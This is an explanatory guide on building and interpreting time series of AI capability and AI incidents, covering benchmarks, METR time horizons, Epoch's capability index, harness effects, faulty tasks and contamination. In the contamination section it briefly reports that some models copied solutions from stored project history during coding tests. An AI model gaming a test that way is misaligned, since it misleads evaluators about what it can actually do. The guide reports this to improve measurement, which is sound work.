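# Time series of AI capability and AI incidents: how to build them and test theories against them

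## What is being measured, and the terms needed

A time series is a set of comparable measurements of one quantity at successive dates. Researchers keep two kinds of series on artificial intelligence (AI). Capability series track how well AI systems perform on tests, and incident series track reports of harm in which an AI system played a part. Researchers use them to find out how fast AI systems are becoming more capable and whether the harm they cause is growing.

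*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people open to serious harm. Better time series would shorten the wait, but badly built ones can make acting too early or waiting too long look justified.

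### Capability and incidents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. One example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable at its release date. OpenAI's o1 was a frontier model in December 2024, when it set a record on an index maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. It still counts as a frontier model for that date, although newer systems have long surpassed it. A frontier series therefore tracks a succession of different models rather than one model as it ages.

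The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. A second measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each tested model a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. A two-hour horizon at 50% means METR expects the model to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model itself may finish them in minutes.

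The unit for measuring harm is the incident, an event in which, according to some report, an AI system caused or contributed to harm, as a given database defines it. One example is a lawyer filing a court motion that contains rulings a chatbot invented. Databases define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database is a public archive whose editors write up events from news articles, court filings and similar documents. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out rules that admit both alleged harm and near harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that finds events in the news automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves the word "incident" for events that led to harm and calls an event that could plausibly have led to harm a "hazard".

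Suppose a fraudster clones a relative's voice and a bank employee stops the transfer. The AI Incident Database's rules classify this as a near-harm event, which is recorded as an incident, but it looks more like a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Neither classification is wrong, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. "The number of AI incidents last year" therefore has a definite meaning only when the database is specified.

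### What makes a list of numbers a time series

Eurostat's *Time series* (2021), a glossary entry from the European Union's statistical office, describes a time series as a sequence of data showing how a variable changes over time, normally at regular intervals. One of its examples is the annual change in the EU birth rate over a decade. Insee's *Time series*, from the French statistical office, makes regular intervals part of the definition. AI data can rarely meet that condition, because companies release models when they choose to and harmful events happen on no schedule, whereas statistical offices collect most economic series at set times. In an AI series, the quantity being measured must stay the same, one rule must determine what is included, and every observation must have a date.

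Time horizons are in hours of human work, but the tasks used to measure them can change. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and updated 53 others, in some cases with a new estimate of how long a human needs. METR keeps the results from the two suites separate, as Time Horizon 1.0 and Time Horizon 1.1. Drawing a line from a 1.0 value to a 1.1 value mixes changes in the models with changes in the test.

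The rule for which models enter a series matters just as much. Suppose five models come out in one year and score 40, 45, 43, 52 and 50 percent on the same benchmark, in that order. A researcher who enters only models that beat every earlier one gets the series 40, 45, 52, which can never fall. A researcher who enters every release gets two dips, and one who takes the average for the year gets 46. All three rules are legitimate, but they suit different questions, and a series that switches between them can't be used to answer any of those questions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guarded against this by preparing each dataset in four ways, including record-setting models only and the main numbered releases of three large developers, and checking that its conclusions held in all four.

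Entry rules can also shift without anyone intending to change the series. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and skips some releases, so a gap in its chart is not evidence that progress paused. In November 2024, the OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to large language models for recognising incidents, and began reclassifying earlier events in the same way. Until that work is complete, a jump in the count around that month could come from the change of classifier alone.

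A model is usually dated by its release, but an incident can have several candidate dates. A lender's software might first turn down applicants unfairly in 2022, draw a lawsuit in 2024 and reach the newspapers in 2025. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the first known date in this order: the harmful event; the first harm in an ongoing episode; the earliest identifiable event in a bounded series; a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation; the first public report; and the publication of the main source. Under this order the lender's case belongs to 2022. A chart by publication date would place it in 2025, and enough such cases would give the two charts different shapes.

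### Trends, breakpoints and vintages

A trend is the overall direction and pace of a series, ignoring the scatter of individual points. A breakpoint is a date at which the slope or level of a trend changes. For example, Epoch AI reported that frontier models gained about 8 points a year on its index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, which makes two trends with a breakpoint in April 2024. The date of a breakpoint does not identify its cause, which in a capability series could be a new way of training models or a new set of test questions.

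A vintage is the version of a data series as it stood on a given date, before later revisions. The term comes from economic statistics, where archives keep the old versions. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* gives the example of US employment in September 2017, which the first release showed falling by 33,000 jobs and later releases showed rising by up to 38,000. Someone who wrote in early October 2017 that employment had fallen was correctly reporting the vintage then available.

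AI series have vintages too, although their users often forget to note them. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical procedure that had affected its measurements, so a chart copied in February can show different values for the same models than one copied in April. The ECI changes by design, because Epoch AI estimates all scores jointly. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that new models and new test results can shift an old model's score even if its own data have not changed. Incident counts also change for clerical reasons. When editors of the AI Incident Database merge two entries for the same company, the company's total changes without any new event. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers to record the date of the copy they used, which is also worth doing for every number in a capability series.

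### Doubling times and logarithmic axes

Some quantities grow by roughly the same amount each year, and others by roughly the same proportion. The natural summary for the second kind is the doubling time, the time it takes the quantity to double. A time horizon that grows from one hour to two in six months, and to four in the next six, has a doubling time of six months.

If H₀ is the starting value and d the doubling time, the value after a time t is

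H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

Taking logarithms to base 2 of both sides gives

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d.

The right-hand side is a straight line in t with slope 1/d. A logarithmic axis plots the logarithm of each value, so equal distances along it represent equal ratios. For example, the step from 15 to 30 minutes is as tall as the step from 120 to 240 minutes. Steady doubling therefore appears as a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter. An invented series shows the arithmetic.

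| Month | Time horizon (minutes) | Gain since last row (minutes) | log₂ of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | – | 3.91 |
| 6 | 30 | 15 | 4.91 |
| 12 | 60 | 30 | 5.91 |
| 18 | 120 | 60 | 6.91 |
| 24 | 240 | 120 | 7.91 |

The gains in minutes keep growing, and on an ordinary axis the curve seems to turn sharply upward near the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends. But the last column rises by exactly one per row, and nothing about the process changed in month 18. A real acceleration, meaning a shorter doubling time, would bend the curve upward on the logarithmic axis.

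Two observations are enough to compute a doubling time, d, but not enough to make it reliable. If the horizon goes from 20 to 90 minutes in 13 months, it has grown 4.5-fold, so d = 13 × ln 2 / ln 4.5, or about six months. Small differences in d lead to large differences in growth. Over two years, the horizon grows 16-fold if d is six months and 64-fold if d is four months.

Not every series has a sensible doubling time. A benchmark score of 60 percent cannot double, because the maximum is 100 percent. The ECI has no meaningful zero, because Epoch AI set its scale arbitrarily, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the differences between models would be the same, but a "doubling" from 75 to 150 would become a move from −25 to 50. The ECI's trend therefore has to be given in points per year, on a linear axis. Epoch AI noted that, when it launched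 the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a straight line in points could still accompany a steady doubling in hours. Incident counts have a true zero and can double, but a month without incidents cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis, because zero has no logarithm.

The meaning of "linear" or "exponential" growth depends on the scale, which is easy to lose track of. When Epoch AI compared possible growth curves, it took the logarithm of the time horizons but left the ECI untransformed. "Linear" growth in the log horizons therefore means that the hours double at regular intervals, and "exponential" growth means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

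### The order of work

The work has four steps: build the series, state a tentative theory, test it on data not used to fit it, and only then deduce consequences from it. Even careful deduction is only as reliable as its premises, and premises about AI progress often go untested. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) declined to assert even the familiar claim that the gap between humans and AI is widening, because they considered it wrong on some metrics and hard to prove as stated.

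Building a time series comes before testing theories against it, although philosophers dispute whether anyone can measure something without already having a theory. In practice, this means writing down the quantity, the entry rule, the dating rule and the vintage before looking for a pattern, because someone who has already seen a pattern will be tempted to choose the rule that makes it cleaner.

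A tentative theory is a provisional explanation, stated precisely enough that new data could count against it. "AI is advancing at a breathtaking pace" is too vague to qualify, because it is hard to say what result would contradict it. A usable theory might be that the 50% time horizon of record-setting models on this task suite will keep doubling every five to seven months until the end of next year, because developers keep spending more on training. If the horizon doubled only once in a year, that would count against the theory. The claim about spending needs a separate test, since the horizon could double on schedule for some other reason.

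The test needs fresh data because a curve can fit old data well and still predict badly. For example, a curve with five adjustable numbers can pass exactly through five points and still miss the sixth by a wide margin. One way to get fresh data is to wait for new models. Another, which Epoch AI used, is to hold back the later part of the existing series. Epoch AI fitted each candidate curve to the early part, measured how far its predictions fell from the later part, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process. It chose its main measure, the error over the following six months, in advance, which left less room to favour a curve after seeing the results.

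Deduction comes last. Suppose the horizon is now four hours and we want to know when it will reach a 40-hour working week. That is a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings. It would take 20 months with a doubling time of six months, 13 with four months, and 40 with a year. The arithmetic is valid each time, so the answers differ only because the assumed doubling times differ. Applying the conclusion to office work in general requires another premise, because METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The claim that the same doubling time holds for the work of accountants or nurses is a separate theory and needs its own time series.

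## Collecting benchmark scores that can be compared over time

A researcher who builds a capability series from benchmark scores has to make five choices, in this order: the benchmark and its version, the models to include, the date to assign to each score, the test conditions, and whose results to accept.

### Five choices

Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different sets of tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair 500 faults reported in open-source software. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI runs only 484 of them, because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Leaving out tasks hardly affects scores in the middle of the scale. Epoch AI gives the example of a model whose score moves from 59.9% to 59.8%. The effect could be larger near the top, because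 a model that fails only those 16 tasks gains 3.2 points when a tester leaves them out.

Researchers only partly control which models they can include, because testers have their own rules about which models they will test. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, requires commercial providers to earn more than $10 million a month before it will verify their models. Its verified scores are therefore a poor guide to what small developers have achieved.

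A benchmark score should usually be dated by the model's release. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and scored a selection of older models on the new version. Dating those scores by evaluation would put models of different ages in the same month. But a 2024 model tested with 2026 software may get a score that nobody could have got from it in 2024, so the record should include both the release date and the evaluation date.

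The conditions of the test are the harness (the software, tools and instructions wrapped around the model) and the compute budget. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* specifies them for the hardest part of the benchmark. The model may run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. It may use one million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and at 660,000 it has to submit an answer. Budgets matter because a model that exhausts its budget on a problem scores the same as one that can't solve it. According to its notes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts tasks without a full output as incorrect.

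The last choice is whether to accept scores from developers, outside testers or both. If both are included, they have to be recorded separately.

### The record sheet

*Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format for test results, because a score alone leaves out most of what a later reader needs to interpret it. The format records who ran the test, which model they tested, the settings, how they computed the score and, where available, the result on each task. A time series also needs dates, versions and an error estimate. The sheet below combines an invented model with Epoch AI's real FrontierMath settings.

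| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model, exact version, reasoning effort | Model X, May version, high effort |
| Release date | 4 May 2026 |
| Evaluation date | 20 June 2026 |
| Benchmark and version | FrontierMath Tier 4, v2 |
| Task set and number of tasks | Private set, 41 problems |
| Harness and tools | Epoch AI's harness; Python |
| Budget | 1,000,000 tokens per problem |
| Scoring rule and number of runs | One point per correct answer; one run |
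| Score and standard error | 24 of 41, or 58.5%; 7.7 points |
| Tester, and ties to developers | Epoch AI; OpenAI funded the benchmark |
| Source and date of copy | Results page, copied 1 July 2026 |
| Result on each task | Saved |

The number of tasks scored should have its own field because it often differs from the benchmark's stated total. Tier 4 has 43 problems, but two are public and Epoch AI normally scores models on the other 41.

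### How the entry rule changes the pace

Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways. The first keeps only the models that set a record, and the second keeps only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. The other two turn the record-setters into a series with a value for every calendar day. The daily best series gives the highest score that any model had reached by that day, so it stays flat between records. The daily interpolated series joins each record to the next with a straight line.

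Under the record-setter rule, a developer who splits one six-point upgrade into three releases of two points adds three observations instead of one. Anyone who counts records per year will see three times as much progress. A line fitted to the points also gives more weight to periods with many releases. The numbered-release rule removes most of the small steps, but it misses any record set by another company, and it relies on developers to reserve new numbers for substantial upgrades.

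The daily best has a less obvious fault. Suppose the ability of the newest models rises by one point a month for two years. Developers release a model every six months in the first year, starting in month 0, and every month in the second.

| Series | Average, year 1 | Average, year 2 | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily best, if releases had stayed half-yearly | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Daily best, with monthly releases in year 2 | 3 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
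| Daily interpolated, with monthly releases in year 2 | 6 | 18 | 12 |

Only the release schedule sped up. With half-yearly releases, the best available model is on average three points behind what developers could build, and with monthly releases it is only half a point behind. As that gap narrows, the staircase of best released scores rises faster, which looks like faster progress. Interpolation removes this effect, which is why Epoch AI included it. However, it gives the days before a release scores that no released model had yet reached, so it suits questions about the pace of development better than questions about what users could do on a given day.

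### Sampling error

A benchmark contains a limited number of problems, and another set of equally hard ones would have produced a somewhat different score. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error, which is the typical size of that difference, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 48% on 50 problems has a standard error of √(0.48 × 0.52/50) = 0.071, or about 7 points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 34% to 62%. Quadrupling the number of problems halves the standard error. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, the results page of a larger coding benchmark, gives intervals computed this way on 730 problems. A score of 48% there would have a 95% interval of about 3.6 points either way.

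The gap between two models' scores includes the error in both. If a second model scores 58% on the 50 problems, the gap is 10 points, and its standard error is also about 10 points if the two results are treated as independent. But both models were tested on the same problems. If the second solved every problem the first did, plus five more, the standard error of the gap falls to roughly 4 points. This calculation requires each model's saved result on every problem.

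Sampling error also distorts a series of record scores. If five models have equal ability, each with an expected score of 48% and an independent standard error of 7 points, the best of the five will score about 56% on average. A chart of record scores would then show progress even though ability hadn't changed. Real models are tested on the same problems, so their errors are less independent and the false gain is smaller, but it still grows with the number of releases.

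The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. For 40 correct answers out of 41, it gives an interval that extends above 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for such scores, runs from about 87% to just under 100%.

### The harness

The clearest case of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the same model, on the same non-public games, under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to summarise long conversations.

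| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

ARC Prize published the headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day, so none of the 37-point difference is progress. At low effort, the harness adds 80 points. The costs in the table also exceed the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy, which is a good reason to record what a run cost as well as what the rules allowed.

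OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the mechanism using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

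These results make it easy to produce a false trend. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% on the non-public games with GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the comparison, which the site's own launch coverage had repeated. When both models use the Standard harness, the score still rises by a very large amount, from 7.8% to 62.7%, but the gain is 55 percentage points instead of 92.

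OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness gives the better measurement. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its products use, because its models learned to work with retained reasoning. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that differences between scores reflect the models. It also has reason to distrust elaborate harnesses, since The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This example is weaker evidence against the Provider Adapter, because that harness contained human work on the game itself, whereas retained reasoning is a general feature.

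Both positions can distort a time series. A harness that never changes may increasingly understate newer models as developers train them to rely on other features. A harness that changes with every model mixes progress in models with progress in software. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, so a researcher can keep them as two series. A tester who has to replace a harness can rerun older models to keep scores comparable. Epoch AI did this in February 2026, when it upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness and token limits. Scores rose significantly, so it re-tested key models and by default charts only results from the new version.

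### Faulty tasks

A wrong answer key lowers the highest score that a correct solver can reach. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a change to 42% of them. The changes affected 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. If all 19 had been impossible to get right under the original answer key, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on that tier.

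The corrections to FrontierMath raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* on backlist, a feed that relays Epoch AI's posts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the new version showed "a significant increase in AI math capabilities". The models had not changed that week, so only their measured ability had increased. A series that joins old-version scores to new ones would show this increase as progress in June 2026.

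Coding benchmarks have a different weakness, which is that the automatic tests used to grade repairs can be flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, and others checked for extra features that the description had left out.

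The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were hard for o3. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. Because OpenAI picked tasks that a model had failed, its audit was likely to find tests that were too strict and to miss tests that were too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined the opposite case, repairs that had passed the automatic tests. Four maintainers of three of the software projects reviewed these repairs and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers can reject a working repair for its style, so their standard is stricter than correctness, but the result does suggest that a pass overstates how useful the repair is.

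OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation that July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by humans found 200 broken tasks among 731, and that engineers found 249 in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An outside audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15–24% were unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests could pass an incomplete fix. Scale AI has since released a second version with 642 validated tasks, according to Morph, a software vendor that tracks the results.

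### Questions seen in training

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. SWE-bench Verified draws its problems from public code that many developers use to train models. To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it does not measure how much that raised their scores.

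Results from Vals AI, which tests models with one harness, give an indirect sign of the size. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* with 97.0%. A model that passed every sound task and failed the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%. If Vals AI used all 500 tasks with the original tests, Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the tasks whose flaws OpenAI had described as making them extremely difficult or impossible. The model may have remembered the original repairs, it may be good at guessing what the tests require, or the audit may have overstated the flaws in some tasks.

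A model can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history. Before each SWE-bench Verified run, Epoch AI deletes the project history from after the task's starting point and blocks network access.

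The usual defence is to keep the questions private. ARC Prize requires providers not to retain its test data. It also compares scores on public and non-public tasks, because a change in the gap can reveal exposure. That check is weak when scores are low. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize accepts a submission if the two scores are within 15 points of each other, so a model that scores 8% on the non-public games could score up to 23% on the public ones and still pass.

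### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, which is 40 of 41 problems. The next model can solve at most one more problem, however much better it is, so the series will look as if progress had stopped. Vals AI has stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models for this reason.

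Benchmarks also fail to separate models at the bottom of the scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that the original GPT and the much more capable GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath. Scores on a single benchmark therefore tend to stay flat, rise steeply and then flatten again, even if ability rises steadily throughout. Guessing and faulty tasks narrow the range of scores further, because blind guessing averages 25% on questions with four options and errors in the tasks can keep the top score below 100%.

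For one of its indices, Epoch AI rescaled the raw scores to allow for this:

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing rate)/(highest possible score − guessing rate),

with negative results set to zero. With a guessing rate of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw 40% becomes 21%. The adjustment makes the ends of the scale comparable across tests, but it cannot recover differences between models that all sit at the ceiling. For that a researcher needs harder tasks, and a way of joining the old benchmark to the new one.

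### Scores from developers

Developers have an interest in the scores they publish, and they can revise them without notice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement. The FrontierMath Tier 4 score for Claude Fable 5.1, a rival model from Anthropic, was 87.8% in the first copy, 78% about three hours later and 83% the next day. On 41 problems, those figures correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. The score for OpenAI's Astra stayed at 97.6%, so its lead was about 10, 20 or 15 points depending on when someone copied the page.

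OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that its changes were corrections. Some of the changes favoured competitors. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed to a more questionable practice, "benchmaxxing", in which a developer repeats a test under different conditions and keeps the best result. OpenAI said in its announcement that its scores were the maximum at any reasoning effort. Such a maximum tends to rise with the number of settings tried, just as a record tends to rise with the number of releases.

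Outside testers can also have ties to AI companies. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Fortune (2025) reported that this became public only when OpenAI presented its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on the benchmark. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but it discloses them and gives donors no say over testing. The record sheet should list such ties even without signs that they affected a score.

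SWE-Bench Pro shows why a table of benchmark scores needs a separate column for who ran each test. OpenAI describes the best score as rising from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure matches GPT-5's result in the benchmark's launch paper, *SWE-Bench Pro*, which used one harness for all models. In the autumn of 2026, months after OpenAI gave the 80.3% figure, the best score on Scale AI's standardised public table was 61.5%, while a list of developers' own claims reached 89.9%, according to Morph. Those two scores belong to different models, and Scale AI had not tested several of the newest ones, so the 28-point gap doesn't show how much developers exaggerate. Finding out how much of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% came from better models would require running the model that scored 80.3% in the launch paper's harness.

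## Joining many benchmarks into one capability scale

Retesting models with the same harness makes their scores on a benchmark comparable, but the benchmark can still saturate. Ho and colleagues point out that benchmarks now saturate too quickly for a single one to show a long trend. A series covering several years therefore has to join benchmarks of different difficulty.

The usual tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability and task difficulty together from test results. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams.

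### Capability, difficulty and slope

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(a(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If C equals D, the score is σ(0), or 50%. A benchmark's difficulty is therefore the capability at which a model should score 50%.

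The formula also works backwards. A score p puts the model at

C − D = ln(p/(1 − p))/a.

The log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are 0 when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1, and two models score 88% and 27% on it. The log-odds of 88% are ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, and those of 27% are ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1. The first model is about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second is about 1 unit below it, so the models are about 3 units apart.

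The slope, or discrimination, of a benchmark is how sharply its score rises with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

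A steep benchmark, where scores rise quickly with capability, is good at separating models of similar ability, but models soon score too high for it to tell them apart. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its capability scale since September 2024. At that pace, they would take about 11 months to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and two and a half years on WeirdML.

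### How shared models link two tests

Two benchmarks can be joined if some models have scores on both. In the invented example below, both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the difficulty of the easy one is set to 0.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 4 |

Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, which places its capability at 0, and model B scores 88%, which places its capability at 2. B's capability is 1 unit below the hard benchmark's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. Model C's capability is 1 unit above that difficulty, at 4. C is therefore 4 units above A, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

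The estimates of the hard benchmark's difficulty and C's capability both depend on B, the one model tested on both benchmarks. If the hard benchmark has 50 problems, the standard error of B's 27% is about 6 points. A score of 33%, about one standard error higher, would have put the hard benchmark's difficulty at 2.7 instead of 3, and C's capability at 3.7 instead of 4. If the slopes are unknown, at least two shared models are needed, because the slope is estimated from how far apart the same two models score on each benchmark.

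According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the organisation, Anthropic runs its own version of the ECI with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

### Fitting 1,324 scores

Ho and colleagues applied the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests and others from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link one benchmark to another. Google DeepMind, whose models appear on the scale, paid for the work and employs two of the five authors.

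The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty for extreme values.

The scores alone cannot determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, a 2019 common-sense test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. That left 253 numbers to estimate: 179 capabilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes.

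The choice of WinoGrande makes little difference, since the estimates changed only slightly when Ho and colleagues fixed other benchmarks instead. The selection of benchmarks matters somewhat more. They refitted the model 100 times, each time dropping a random part of the benchmarks. The estimated gain in capability was 0.55 units per year with the full set, and between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the refits.

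The scale is least reliable where scores are close to 0% or 100%. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 51% raises a model's estimated capability by 0.04 units, while going from 1% to 2% raises it by 0.7. One lucky answer on a 50-problem benchmark can therefore change a weak model's estimate a lot. New benchmarks have the same problem because almost every model scores near 0%. Ho and colleagues think this makes their fit overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

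### From raw units to the ECI

The raw numbers are awkward to use. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that these two models score 130 and 150. With the figures from the paper, the conversion is

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81)/(2.65 − 1.81).

One raw unit therefore corresponds to about 24 ECI points. The table compares the paper's converted values with Epoch AI's values based on data from 1 September 2026.

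| Model | Capability in the paper | Converted to ECI | ECI, September 2026 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 | 113.4–123.8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 130 | 130 | none |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
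| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 | none |

The conversion is approximate because the paper's GPT-5 figure is for high reasoning effort, while the model fixed at 150 used medium effort, according to a reply under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Even so, the two sets of values differ by at most 1.5 points.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their scores, not because it has measured them perfectly. The other models' intervals describe their positions relative to these two and tend to be wider for models further from them. GPT-5.1, at 149.6, has an interval just over 2 points wide. Claude Fable 5 set a record in June 2026 with 162.5, 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, but both models have intervals about 6 points wide. We therefore can't tell confidently from the table which of the two is more capable, although applying a rule that admits only record-setting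 models requires ranking them.

### Why old scores change

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI listed o1 at 142.3, while the September data put it at 142.7. Results for other models can cause such a shift. If several new models do worse than expected on a benchmark that o1 took, the fit may raise the estimated difficulty of that benchmark, which in turn raises o1's score. The revision here is small. At 14 points a year, 0.4 points is about ten days of progress.

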